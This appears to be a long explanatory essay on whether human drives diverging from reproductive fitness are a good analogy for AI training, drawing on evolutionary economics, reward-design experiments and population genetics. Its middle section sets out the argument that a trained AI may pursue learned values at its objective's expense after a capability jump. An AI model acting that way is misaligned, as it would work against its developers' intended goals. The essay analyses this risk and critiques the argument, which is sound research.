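# Human drives, reproductive fitness and the analogy to AI training

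## The argument from evolution and the two claims inside it

Natural selection gave human beings drives such as hunger, sexual desire and affection, and in ancestral conditions people who acted on these drives tended to leave more descendants. Selection worked on one measure, reproductive success, but it produced people who care about many things and seldom about that measure. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it, treat this history as a precedent. Their argument from evolution is that training an AI might likewise produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers optimised for.

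The usual example in the argument from evolution is contraception. Couples who use it feel the same desire their ancestors felt, but the desire no longer produces children. The argument makes two claims. The first, drive persistence, is that a drive works in modern people much as it did in their ancestors. The second is that the fitness link, the statistical and causal relation between having or acting on a drive and reproducing, has broken.

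Either claim could be true without the other. If sexual desire halved over ten generations in a population without contraception, people who felt more of it would still have more sex and more children. The drive would have changed, but its link to reproduction would have held. Thirst has presumably kept both its character and its link to reproduction, since people who do not drink still die before they can reproduce. Physiology and psychology provide evidence about whether a drive has persisted, while birth records provide evidence about whether it is still linked to reproduction.

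The example of the couple can also mislead, because one household is weak evidence about a population. Suppose people with strong desire averaged 6.6 children before contraception and 2.2 after it, while people with weak desire averaged 5.4 before and 1.8 after. Births have fallen by two thirds in both groups, but people with strong desire still have 22% more children than people with weak desire. A fall in family size therefore does not by itself show that the link between desire and number of children has broken.

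### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring survive to breed. Variants that leave more copies become more common. Small advantages add up quickly. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala reproduces a textbook illustration in which two genotypes start with ten individuals each. One has a fitness of 3 offspring per generation and the other has a fitness of 4. After seven generations, the fitter genotype makes up almost 90% of the population.

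Counting an individual's own offspring leaves something out, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Inclusive fitness, a concept that the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, covers an organism's success in passing on its genes both through its own offspring and through help given to relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write it for an individual whose behaviour departs from the population average by a small amount $\Delta z$:

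$$W_{IF} = \bar{w} + (\beta_0 + \beta_1 r)\,\Delta z$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is average reproductive success, $\beta_0$ is the effect of the behaviour on the individual's own reproduction, and $\beta_1$ is its effect on the reproduction of a social partner. The partner's gain is multiplied by the relatedness $r$, which is one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins and zero for strangers. If helping leaves the helper with $c$ fewer offspring and the recipient with $b$ more, the bracket becomes $-c + br$, and the behaviour spreads when $br > c$. Giving up one child to help a full sibling therefore spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. Any extra children an individual has because its kin are unusually helpful count towards the kin's total and not its own, since otherwise the same child would count twice.

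Very few people have ever made this calculation about their own lives. Wild and West's formulation is consistent with that. They write that organisms come to look "as if" someone had designed them to maximise inclusive fitness, and they call even this an approximation, though an incredibly useful one.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

The "as if" rests on a distinction between how an organism produces a behaviour and why the behaviour evolved. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, explained it with a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He gave four equally legitimate causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution. The days had shortened past a certain point. A cold air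 mass had come over that day on a northerly wind. The short days and the cold air are proximate causes, which set off this particular flight by acting on the bird's physiology. The lack of food in winter and the inherited constitution are ultimate causes, with a history of many thousands of generations. Mayr thought that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments about "the cause" of something if they had noticed that one side meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate one.

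Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded the scheme to four questions. Nesse (2018) gives the modern wording in *Tinbergen's four questions*. The proximate questions concern mechanism (how a trait works) and ontogeny (how it develops in one life). The evolutionary questions concern phylogeny (the trait's history across species) and adaptive significance (what it did for survival and reproduction). For sexual desire, hormones belong under mechanism, and puberty and experience under ontogeny. On adaptive significance, Fleischman (2016) argues in *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* that intense sexual pleasure is a primary reinforcer (a reward that works without prior learning) and evolved because it reinforced behaviour that led to conception.

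Conception is an ultimate cause in that account, and nobody needs to be thinking about it. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on the language of purpose in biology, uses Mayr's warbler to make the same point. A biologist can explain the whole migration without assuming that the bird has fitness or reproduction as a goal.

Everyday words such as "prefer" and "favour" blur the distinction. *Interbirth intervals*, a paper on the spacing of births, provides an example. Women often conceive again sooner after a birth than they wish to. If natural selection shaped the return of fertility, the interval women want is probably longer than the one that maximised their fitness. Biologists may therefore write that selection "favours" the shorter interval, whether or not anyone wants it. Modern technology did not cause this difference between the two intervals.

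### Three levels in the human case

The human case has three levels, because there is an intermediate stage between the ultimate cause and a person's actual plans. The outermost level is fitness, which summarises how copies of genes fared over generations and is not a thing inside any brain.

Genes produce drives by building reward circuitry, the brain systems that mark experiences as good or bad and so steer learning. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. The taste bud makes the organism want more food like what it has just eaten, but does not obtain food itself.

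The third level consists of the goals that people learn during their lives, such as opening a bakery or marrying a particular person. Genes don't specify these goals. Within-lifetime learning, the change in one brain from birth to death, produces them from the person's drives and experiences.

Genes specify some behaviors more fully than others, as Mayr showed with two birds. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, yet seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, because it inherits the ability to recognize them without ever having seen one. A newly hatched goose inherits only a readiness to learn what its parent looks like, and accepts the first moving object it can follow. Human drives probably include both kinds, so the distinction between drives and learned goals is less sharp than the terms imply.

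### How training gives an AI its values

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose an outer objective, a measure that scores what the network does and so determines how training changes it. A language model is first scored on how well it predicts the next piece of a text, and later often by human raters or automatic tests. A program runs the network on examples, computes the score, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After an enormous number of these adjustments, a network that began with random numbers becomes capable.

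Developers pick the data and the measure, but no programmer writes goals into the system. It ends up with whatever dispositions scored well, and these are its trained values. The outer objective also differs from the intended goal, which is what the developers want the system to pursue. For instance, raters may give high marks to an answer that merely sounds right.

Training also ends at some point, and people then use the system in conditions that may differ from those it was trained in, which researchers call a distribution shift. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, an essay on the risks of this kind of training, predicts that AI systems will learn goals that carry over to a wider range of unfamiliar settings. The human precedent is supposed to support this prediction.

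### The argument and where its claims merge

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay supplied the biological half of the argument. Its thesis, from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), is that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. Yudkowsky wrote that people have the same taste buds today but in a different context, so the taste now leads to chocolate, weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children. The claim that the taste buds are the same is a claim about drive persistence. The chain from chocolate to fewer children is a claim about the fitness link, and a strong one, because it means that the taste now reduces fitness, not just that it has stopped increasing it. Yudkowsky offered the chain as an illustration and gave no birth figures.

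Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting disaster that he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now hosts a later edition. In item 16 of that edition, he argues that training a system hard on an exact measure does not make that measure the system's goal. Humans are the one known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and they "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". In item 15, he writes that human behaviour remained aligned with fitness through some 40,000 years of a 50,000-year rise, and that even the arrival of farming did not end this at once. He argues that technology, including contraception, then advanced very fast by the standards of natural selection, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour aligned with fitness failed at the same time.

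Nate Soares, also of MIRI, elaborated the point soon afterwards in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted a "sharp left turn", a stage at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. His analogy begins with apes that eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of fitness, because they cannot reason about it. Humans can reason about fitness, but they still do not eat or have sex for its sake. They invent condoms, and they resist anyone who would take away their enjoyment of good food. He added that the smartest humans are not eager to rewire their brains to eat only for the sake of reproduction.

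Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Over many generations natural selection kept the genetic variants that raised inclusive fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not have inclusive fitness as their goal. They have drives whose satisfaction usually raised it in ancestral conditions.
3. When human abilities and surroundings changed, people went on satisfying the drives, and doing so stopped serving fitness.
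4. AI training resembles natural selection in that it adjusts a system by an outer measure without writing in the system's goals.
5. An AI will therefore probably acquire values that merely accompany the outer objective during training, and it will pursue them at the objective's expense once its abilities or its conditions change enough.

Step 3 combines the two claims, drive persistence ("People went on satisfying the drives") and the broken link ("stopped serving fitness"). Step 2 depends on neither, because it is about what is in people's minds and would have been just as true of a forager with ten surviving children. So contraception might show that humans' lack of fitness as a goal came to matter, but it does not show that they lack it.

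The two claims also have different implications for AI. If human drives persisted when circumstances changed, that is some reason to expect trained values to persist too, which is good if the values are. If following those drives stopped increasing reproductive fitness, there is a reason to expect that acting on trained values can stop serving the objective that produced them. Someone who confuses the two claims may take evidence that the drives are stable as evidence that they no longer increase fitness.

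Sotala shows that a person can accept one claim and reject the other. He agrees that people still have the drives that selection gave them, but denies that contraception cut a connection between those drives and reproduction that had held until then. He points out that sexual desire was never enough to produce surviving children, and that people also want children and want to look after them. Infanticide and neglect limited families long before modern contraception, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. He therefore draws nearly the opposite moral, that the human case is weak evidence that an AI will keep the values it was selected for. His evidence on family size does not settle the matter, because it does not show whether people with stronger desires leave more children than others.

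Sotala's reversal depends on which level of the human case corresponds to an AI's trained values. Steps 1 and 4 of the numbered argument implicitly pair fitness with the outer objective of AI training, so the drives correspond to the AI's trained values, and the precedent looks bad. But reward circuitry also scores behaviour and steers learning, and it does so within a single brain. If it is the better counterpart to the outer objective, trained values correspond to the goals that people learn in life, and those goals should be compared with the drives. That precedent looks milder because many people grow up to care about food, company and their children, though people also learn to diet and to take vows of celibacy.

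## Why natural selection produced drives instead of a desire for fitness

Natural selection favors whatever raises reproduction, yet it did not produce people who want descendants above all and treat everything else as a means to them. Such a person would eat in order to stay able to have children, and would lose interest in sugar once it did more harm than good. Several economists explain the absence of such people by the difference between what one person can learn in a lifetime and what can be learned only over many lifetimes.

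### What a person could learn from births

Someone who eats three meals a day eats more than 20,000 meals in twenty years. Each meal has a taste and within hours brings fullness or sometimes nausea, so a person soon learns which foods are worth looking for. The same person might have a handful of children in that time, each born about nine months after the sex that led to the birth. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. Someone who didn't know where children come from, and had only births to learn from, would have to link a rare event to one of the thousands of things they had done most of a year earlier. Fitness is even harder to observe, because it also depends on whether the children grow up and have children of their own.

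An individual has too few offspring to learn reliably which behaviour produces more, even when it is obvious which behaviour produced each one. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine two options. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, an average of 5/3. Option B reverses the probabilities and averages 4/3. An individual with no initial preference tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and chooses at random after a tie. A produces more with probability 4/9, B produces more with probability 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9. The individual therefore commits to the worse option a third of the time. Three trials of each would still leave a 21% chance of error, and by then the individual would have about nine offspring and little time left to use what it had learned.

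Individuals born with a preference for A don't need a trial. Excluding trial births, they average 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for those who experiment, so their numbers double relative to the experimenters' in about ten generations. The preference works because it reflects what happened to a great many ancestors, which is more evidence than an experimenter can gather in one life.

### Why selection did not simply fix behaviour

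Genes can fix behaviour directly, without preferences, where the right action never changes. But a place where food is plentiful this month may be empty next month, and genes cannot adapt that quickly. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the situation to a principal-agent problem, in which an owner hires a manager who knows more about the daily running of the firm. Nature corresponds to the owner and the individual to the manager. Nobody designs anything in natural selection, but the metaphor describes the division of information well. Many generations of selection have left a record in the genes of what is generally good for reproduction, while the individual can see where food is today.

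Robson makes this precise with a "two-armed bandit", a gambling machine with two levers whose payoffs the player does not know. Each pull yields some level of consumption, which produces offspring at some average rate. A player who judges the levers by births has the small-sample problem again. A player learns something from every pull if it has an inborn scale that scores each level of consumption by the offspring it brings on average. Economists call such a scale a utility function. In a companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson proved that this scale, together with a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities, leads to the evolutionary optimum whatever the levers yield. He also proved the converse, that any rule that achieves the optimum for every possible pair of levers must behave as if it contained that scale.

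Scoring options also takes fewer instructions than specifying every choice between them. With 100 possible foods, fixing the right choice for every pair would take 4,950 instructions, but scoring the foods takes 100. Robson's other comparison is with the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of the game and so scored positions by the pieces left on the board. A program that looks only a few moves ahead plays much better if its scoring favours keeping a queen, even though a queen has no value once the game is over.

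Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores useful ideas from other evolutionary work, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. For instance, if the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms and quick rules of thumb, there may be no single scale on which a person weighs food against sex. That would change the form of the motives more than their subject, since a rule of thumb about food still concerns food rather than descendants.

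### A worked case of mistaken beliefs

Robson's individual cannot learn fast enough from births. Samuelson and Swinkels begin from a different limitation, that people misjudge the consequences of what they do. In their model an agent meets one opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and takes it or leaves it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It has probability $p$ if the agent eats and $q$ if it does not. The agent receives a noisy signal about each probability and must turn both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. The act of eating is worth an additional amount $y$, however things turn out. Writing $\delta$ for the agent's estimate of $p$ minus its estimate of $q$, the agent eats when

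$$y + \delta > 0$$

An agent with $y = 0$ takes no pleasure in food and eats only when it believes that eating will help it survive. Mutations produce agents with different values of $y$, and those whose value makes success most likely come to dominate. If $\Delta = p - q$ is the true difference, the winning value satisfies

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

This means that whenever the agent is indifferent between eating and abstaining, the two are equally good on average. An agent that cares only about the outcome ($y = 0$) meets this condition only if the options it judges to be equally good are, on average, equally good.

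One of their examples shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent observes it perfectly. The chance of success without eating, $q$, is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this. Its signal about $q$ is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it treats the signal as the true value. When the agent judges the two options equally good, eating is better by 1/6 on average, so an agent without a taste for food turns down too many meals. The best value of $y$ is 1/3. An agent that cares only about survival succeeds 50% of the time, and one that also likes eating to this degree succeeds 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew the true value of $q$ would reach 55.6%.

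The taste for food thus partly compensates for the agent's ignorance. In this example the agent is too optimistic about going hungry, but Samuelson and Swinkels give another in which both signals are right on average and an inborn bias is still best, this time against the option. They also prove that an agent which fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better if its only aim were to have as many descendants as possible. A desire for fitness is therefore the best motive only for an agent that knows far more than any animal ever has.

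Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection could adjust people's tastes more easily than it could improve their knowledge. A slightly stronger liking for carrots is a small change, and selection can test it without any gene encoding the reason carrots are good. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would take a vastly larger trial-and-error search. They point out that a fairly complete description of basic grammar, of which people do seem to have some inborn knowledge, fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what is known about nutrition would run to thousands.

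Their model also predicts that the strength of a drive will not match the importance of the act. Courtship needs no pleasure of its own if the agent likes sex and understands that courtship leads to it. At the other extreme, people rarely have good information that it would be wise to stop blinking, and the urge to blink becomes irresistible after a few seconds.

The same reasoning explains some inner conflicts that look like faults. A hunter may have good evidence that today's hunt is dangerous, but poor evidence that a steak already in front of him isn't worth eating, because famine can follow many good years. No single fixed liking for steak suits both decisions, but an added discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten lets him respond well to both. The same discomfort makes cashews on the table harder to resist than cashews in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that such conflicts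 do not come simply from a mismatch between ancestral and modern surroundings. A motive can depart from fitness in particular cases and still be the best available, so such a departure does not show that the drive is no longer linked to reproduction.

How far should motives depart from a plain wish for offspring? Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, derived a formula for a simple case. Let $F$ be fitness, $x$ the action, and $s$ the action that inherited experience alone would recommend. The best utility function is

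$$U = F - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x - s)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the precision of the inherited information as a share of all the information there is. If inherited and personal information are equally precise, $\lambda$ is one half and the penalty for departing from $s$ has a weight of 1. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the weight is 3. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although there are so many rivers to cross that they pose the greater total danger. There is hardly ever a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so an inborn fear serves well. There are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the bank can judge them better.

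Offspring drop out of this formula completely only if personal information is worthless. The theory therefore predicts that wanting children will be one of people's several motives, and that they will sometimes give up expected offspring for something else they value, as Rayo and Robson note about food.

### Searching for the best reward

These models assume that selection finds the best design and that the individual then acts on it perfectly. Computer experiments can drop the second assumption. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers normally write the reward function, the rule that assigns the reward, by hand. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had a computer search for it instead. They fixed a learning program $A$, a set of environments, and a fitness measure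 $F$ that scores a whole lifetime $h$. A 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the optimal reward function as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn at random from the set and $h$ is the lifetime that results when $A$ learns in $E$ from reward $r$. The program learns only from $r$, and $F$ serves only to compare one reward function with another afterwards. The candidates include reward functions that simply copy fitness, so those can win if they are best.

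In the hungry-thirsty task, the program moves around a grid of 36 squares with barriers between its four quarters. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating removes hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds one to fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty program cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and the best one differed from the fitness measure.

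| State | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The program spends nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows matter most. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, and fitness was highest at that value. Every reward function that did better than the best copy of fitness penalized thirst. Too large a penalty lowered fitness, because the program then kept itself supplied with water and ate too rarely.

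A small dislike of thirst helps because water is useful in all of these environments, so the program does not have to learn this in each lifetime. The program still has to learn where the water is. The search over reward functions therefore captured what all the environments had in common, and learning within a lifetime captured what was particular to one of them. This matches Robson's division between inherited preferences and local information, although nobody built that division into the reward.

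In a second task, the food was in boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the program's 20,000-step life, so it could not gain any fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. A program with that reward spent the first half of its life opening them and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while a program with a reward copied from fitness still had to learn that boxes lead to food.

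The follow-up compares reward functions for a program that eats worms. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and when the program eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The program can detect a worm only from the same square. It also plans as though only its present observations mattered, so it predicts worms where it has found them before. When rewarded only for eating worms, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. With no reward, it moved at random and ate about 60. The best reward function gave some weight to eating (0.147) but far more to doing things the program had not done recently (0.989), and with it the program ate about 409.

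Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards unrelated to immediate fitness compensate for an agent's limitations. They add that a reward for fitness alone would have been enough in the box task with a long enough life, stable surroundings and a learning method certain to find the best behaviour. The environments are tiny, and the researchers chose some features to bring out the effect. For example, they set the rate at which open boxes close so that moving between two boxes would work better than waiting at one. However, fitness rose with every meal, so the programs received far more feedback about it than any human gets from births, and a reward that copied fitness was still not the best one.

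### The missing concept and the grandchildren objection

People discussing AI safety often give a simpler explanation, that humans could not have evolved a desire for inclusive fitness because nobody had the concept. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* starts from that observation and adds that anyone who had tried to maximise inclusive fitness without a detailed knowledge of evolutionary biology would have failed badly. The explanation is sound in one respect, because selection can strengthen a desire only if some people already have it to some degree, acting on it increases their reproductive success, and people differ genetically in how strongly they have it.

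Yudkowsky accepts that an organism could in principle have reproduction as its only goal. It would not need hunger, because it would know that it must eat to reproduce. His main explanation for why evolution produced drives instead is historical. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards that came soon after behaviour and were only distantly connected with fitness. An apple tastes good immediately, but the fat it helps an animal store may not affect reproduction until after winter. When brains capable of general planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards that already existed. This took only a small modification, whereas replacing the reward system with a single desire for fitness would have meant rebuilding it, and selection cannot redesign a working brain all at once.

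The objection from grandchildren is a direct test of the missing-concept explanation. People can understand what a grandchild is without the theory of inclusive fitness, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than sweetness or sexual pleasure. If the lack of a concept had been the only obstacle, we would expect people to have evolved an overriding desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible. Many people do want grandchildren and love them, but few would be happier at the thought of a hundred than at the thought of three, and the wish for comfort, friends or interesting work has more influence on what most people do in an ordinary week. This evidence comes from introspection and everyday observation rather than measurement, but the objection requires only that this desire does not dominate.

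So something besides the missing concept must explain why it doesn't. One possibility is that people bent on having grandchildren would have had fewer of them. Working out whether a new friendship or a day of rest would eventually mean more grandchildren takes time and effort, and a forager who enjoyed company would have made the friends anyway. It also requires decades of foresight. Grandchildren arrive later than children, so feedback would have been even scarcer, and a planner who misjudged the long-term effects would have had no inborn liking for food or company to correct the mistake.

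Another possibility is that people who directly desired fitness would have done better, but selection had no way of producing them. Selection modifies what already exists rather than rebuilding it, as Yudkowsky points out, and drives came first. Genes also shape goals only indirectly. They can connect a sugar receptor to reward circuitry because the receptor develops in much the same way in everyone. But each brain has to learn the idea of a grandchild for itself, and there may be no small genetic change that would make that particular idea more desirable.

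The optimal-reward experiments lend some support to the first possibility. The computer tried every candidate reward in its list, including the copies of fitness, so evolutionary history could not have ruled any of them out. The copies lost because the learner was limited, which shows that a limited learner can do better with drives even when a direct reward for fitness is available. The experiments do not show how well a human planner would have done in the ancestral environment, since people can reason about the future and the programs in the hungry-thirsty and box tasks could not. Nobody has run the comparison with anything like a human mind, and both possibilities may be partly right.

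### The dispute over social status

Eli Tyre and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, discussed on LessWrong whether genes can give people an abstract goal at all. Tyre began the exchange with a post titled *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Cultures differ enormously in what they count as high status, which may be money, technical skill or success in war. People nonetheless learn what counts where they live, and some pursue it through careers that last decades and have no ancestral counterpart. Tyre argued that contraception separated sex from reproduction, but that nothing similar seems to have happened to the desire for status, which carried over well into modern civilisation. He took this as a reason to doubt the usual story that evolution failed to align humans.

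Tyre himself raised one difficulty in a footnote. "Social status" may just be the name people give to whatever this part of human motivation ended up aiming at, in which case it is no surprise that the motivation aims at status. Other readers objected that status was not the target of selection, so a strong desire for it hardly counts as a success.

Byrnes doubted that the wish for status involved any concept of status. In his example, Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a film star. An observer can describe both as status-seeking, but Bob's brain need not contain any single idea that connects them. An older part of the brain need only mark each imagined future as desirable when it comes to mind. Byrnes compared this to someone who plans carefully to get meat on some days and vegetables on others, without having a general notion of "eating".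 He thought that genes could make it pleasant to believe that other people like you, but could not do the same for inclusive fitness, which nobody can observe until the person has died. Tyre replied that people seek prestige in such varied settings that an unspoken concept, connected to their planning, seemed a better explanation than separate urges.

In a later restatement, Tyre called the original "a badly written post" and withdrew its larger conclusion. He wrote that evolution did not succeed in aligning humans with inclusive fitness, and that the example of status does not show that aligning AI is easy. He still rejected a claim he had believed in about 2020, that evolution can only give people goals close to the level of the senses. He contrasted status with male sexual preferences. A heterosexual man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive,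 which suggests that he desires visible features and not fertility. No comparable list of sights and sounds explains the desire for status, because people also seek it on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

Byrnes answered with a mechanism he calls Approval Reward. It operates mainly when a person believes that someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good or bad while thinking about or dealing with them. He thinks it must begin when people meet in person and can respond to faces and voices, and that it then extends to situations with a similar meaning, including online conversations. This would explain Tyre's example of forums without an inborn goal of status. Byrnes thinks this trick works for certain social matters because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share an idea, and he sees no way to extend it to an arbitrary concept such as inclusive fitness.

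Another participant pointed out that Tyre's argument combined several properties of a goal. People use their understanding of the world to pursue status, and they plan for it over years, but neither fact shows that their status-related motives form a single purpose, or that this purpose matches a target anyone could define in advance. Nobody can yet check how accurately people aim at status because, unlike inclusive fitness, it has no such definition. On the evidence in the exchange, Tyre is right that evolved motives can guide long-term plans in unfamiliar surroundings, but he has not shown that selection could have attached those plans to an arbitrary goal.

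The two accounts might still make different predictions. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital companions. If someone knew that the flattery did not raise their standing with other people and still found it just as satisfying, that would be evidence for a reward for apparent approval and against an inborn goal of status.

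## Whether natural selection has an objective, and how departure from it is measured

Evolutionary biologists have two equations for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. They apply to any trait that varies between individuals, including the strength of a drive if someone can measure it. Drive persistence and the fitness link correspond to different quantities in these equations, so the same data can support one claim and contradict the other.

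### The Price equation

The more general equation comes from George Price, who worked it out around 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Imagine a population with several types of people who differ in how strongly they feel some drive. Let $q_i$ be the share of type $i$ among the parents, $z_i$ the strength of its drive, and $w_i$ the average number of offspring it leaves. If $\bar{w}$ is the average for the whole population, then type $i$ produces a share $q_i' = q_i w_i / \bar{w}$ of the next generation. Finally, let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between the average drive of type $i$'s offspring and that of type $i$ itself. The change in the population's average drive, $\Delta\bar{z}$, is

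$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

The first sum is the change that occurs because some types leave more offspring than others. The second is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their own parents. Biologists usually write the same thing in statistical notation:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

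The covariance of offspring number and drive, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is positive when people with a stronger drive tend to have more offspring and negative when they have fewer. $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average difference in drive between offspring and parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Frank attributes the first term to natural selection. The second term covers everything else, such as mutation or a new kind of food.

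A general fall in family size cancels out of the first term. If the two groups in the earlier example are the same size, people with strong desire produce 55% of the next generation both before and after contraception.

The equation holds for any population in which descendants can be matched to ancestors. The biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield dismissed it as a tautology for that reason. Frank had called it a mathematical tautology years earlier, but he thinks it is useful because it separates selection from all other causes of change. The equation shows which figures would be evidence that a drive persisted or that its link to reproductive fitness broke, but it can't itself be that evidence because it is always true.

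A covariance also leaves the causes open. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), a trait may raise fitness, high fitness may raise the trait, or a third factor may raise both. With sexual desire all of this is plausible. Desire may lead to children, the work of looking after children may reduce desire, and good health may increase both desire and fertility. Researchers can deal with part of the problem by estimating the effects of several traits at once. If $y$ is health, Frank's version of the selection term becomes

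$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \beta_{wz}\,\mathrm{Var}(z) + \beta_{wy}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,z)$$

where $\beta_{wz}$ is the slope of offspring number on the drive among people of equal health, and $\beta_{wy}$ is the slope on health among people with an equal drive. The second part is what the drive appears to gain because healthy people tend to have more of it. This works only for factors that somebody thought to measure.

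### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a shorter equation, which Frank derives from Price's:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the response to selection, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. $S$ is the selection differential, the difference between the average trait of all potential parents when each is weighted by number of offspring and their unweighted average. $h^2$ is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on.

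The derivation splits each individual's trait into a part that offspring inherit and a part they do not. A parent may have an unusually strong drive partly because of its upbringing. Its offspring lack that part on average, so selection on it has no effect on the next generation. Only the inherited share of $S$, a fraction $h^2$, carries over.

$S$ can itself be divided into two quantities. If each individual's offspring number is first divided by the population average, to give relative fitness, then $S = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$. Here $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the trait and $\beta$ is the selection gradient, the slope of relative fitness on the trait. The breeder's equation becomes

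$$R = h^2\,\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Drive persistence is the claim that the average and spread of $z$ are much the same now as they were in the past. Here $z$ measures only a drive's strength, and other features, such as what sets the drive off, would each need their own $z$. The fitness link is a claim about the slope $\beta$. The two claims are connected because a nonzero slope will shift the average of $z$ over time, at a rate that depends on the variance and heritability of $z$.

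*The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* applies the equation to red deer. Females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives. The selection differential was −1.37 days and the heritability was 0.17, so the equation predicts that births will become about a quarter of a day earlier per generation, or 1.45 days earlier over the 45 years of the study. The predicted shift was 2.04 days among females that died naturally, but indistinguishable from zero among those that people culled. The deer all belonged to one population, so the link between a trait and fitness evidently depends on how animals live and die as well as on the trait.

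The breeder's equation needs stronger assumptions than the Price equation. It assumes that the trait causes the differences in fitness, and that no genetically correlated trait independently affects fitness. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a paper on wild birds, explains that these assumptions may be reasonable when a breeder picks animals by the trait, because the breeder's choice then causes the differences in fitness. They are much more doubtful in nature. A forecast for a human drive would have the same weakness, because genes that affect desire may also affect sociability or willingness to take risks.

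### How the link can reverse while the drive stays the same

Suppose a drive has a standard deviation of 1 and a heritability of 0.3. All numbers in this example are illustrative. At first the slope of relative fitness on the drive is +0.2, so a person one standard deviation above average has 20% more offspring than average. The average drive rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations per generation. Then a new technology changes the slope to −0.05, so such a person has 5% fewer offspring than average, and the average drive falls by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations per generation.

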